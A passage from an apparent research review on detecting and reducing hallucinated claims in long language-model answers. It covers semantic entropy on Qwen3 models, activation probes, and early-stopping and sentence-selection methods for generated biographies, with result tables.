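A method such as SHARS can repair only the errors it detects. Chakrabarti found that semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for unsupported claims that directly follow another unsupported claim than for the first unsupported claim in an answer.

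| Model | Semantic entropy, first error | Directly following errors | Number of first errors | Number of following errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 | 763 | 4,588 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 | 737 | 2,754 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.306 | 0.203 | 708 | 2,110 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.255 | 0.167 | 650 | 1,448 |

A detector that flags everything above a fixed entropy would tend to miss more of the errors that follow the first one, which are nearly four times as numerous as first errors. If it missed the first error, it would be less likely to catch the later ones. This is a practical reason to focus on early errors even if they don't cause later ones.

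Chakrabarti's explanation is that a model becomes confident again soon after an error. The entropy of its next-word probabilities jumps at the start of the first unsupported claim, but half of the increase disappears within one token. By then the false word is in the prefix, and the model can continue fluently from it with little uncertainty. A detector that uses only the model's own probabilities has no information about where a stronger model's predictions would differ.

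The lower semantic entropy figures might instead mean that later false claims are more obscure, with no increase in the model's confidence. To calculate entropy, Chakrabarti had the model write 25 separate answers to the same prompt, and a language model trained to recognize entailment classified each answer as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither. Entropy is high when the answers are divided among these three groups. If a claim concerns a detail so obscure that none of the 25 answers mentions it, they all fall into the "neither" group and the entropy is zero. If 24 answers fall into one group and one into another, the entropy is only 0.17, which is about the average for Qwen3-8B's following errors.

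HalluSE would handle such a claim differently, because it queries the model about the detail directly. If the model has to guess, its answers will probably vary and the entropy will be high. Uncertainty is also easier to measure in a short answer to a specific question, which may explain why SHARS reached 70.1% precision with token entropy, a simpler measure, even though token entropy gives poor results in long answers.

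It would also help to know the entropy of supported claims at the same points. If their entropy also falls later in an answer, false claims could still be distinguishable from them, and the threshold would only need to fall with position.

Detectors can also use a model's internal activity rather than its output probabilities. Obeso and colleagues trained probes on this activity to flag invented names, dates and citations as the model writes them. On long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, their best probe had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy. Such a probe might detect a later error even when the model gives the wrong words high probability. Comparing the probe's accuracy on first and later errors would show whether it avoids the weakness Chakrabarti describes.

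### Stopping early or choosing a better sentence

Spataru and colleagues ended generated biographies early because they tend to get worse as they go on. Their simplest rule stopped LLaMA 2 70B as soon as the end-of-text token was among its ten most likely next tokens. Another rule compared each sentence with three newly generated biographies and stopped the model when agreement fell too far below the first sentence's level.

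| Method | Claims per biography | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Full length | 43.9 | 44.6% |
| Stop when ending is among the ten likeliest choices | 5.4 | 70.3% |
| Stop when agreement falls | 9.7 | 70.2% |
| Stop at the turning point (requires the true labels) | 10.0 | 81.7% |

Precision rises to 70% because the stopping rules discard most of the text, including about two thirds or more of the true claims. The rules don't change what the model writes before it stops, and there is no later text to compare. The gain would be the same whether late errors came from earlier ones or from a lack of well-known facts.

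Spataru and colleagues also tried to restore the model's accuracy by letting it question another language model that could look up information. With one question per biography, precision was 43.9%, slightly lower than with none. With unlimited questions, precision rose to 54.4%, but the biographies were less than half as long and 54 of the 500 contained no facts. The model often asked unnecessary questions and handled wrong replies badly, so the failure shows little about whether a successful correction would have improved the later text.

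A third method kept the biographies at nearly full length. The model wrote five versions of each sentence, and the program chose the one that agreed best with other biographies of the same person, leaving out repeated sentences. Precision rose to 53.3%, with 40.2 claims per biography. The researchers also combined this method with the stopping rule, so we can roughly calculate precision before and after the point where the rule would have stopped.

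| Method | Claims before that point | Precision | Claims after it | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One version of each sentence | 9.7 | 70.2% | 34.2 | 37.3% |
| Best of five versions | 11.6 | 71.1% | 28.6 | 46.0% |

The later text improved by almost nine points. Choosing among five versions of each later sentence would explain this even if the better beginning did not help. The beginning was also only about one point more accurate, so it is unlikely to have improved the rest much. However, the stopping rule determines where the beginning ends, and it may have made the two beginnings look more alike than they were. An experiment that chose the best of five versions for only the first ten claims, and then let the model write normally, would separate the two effects.
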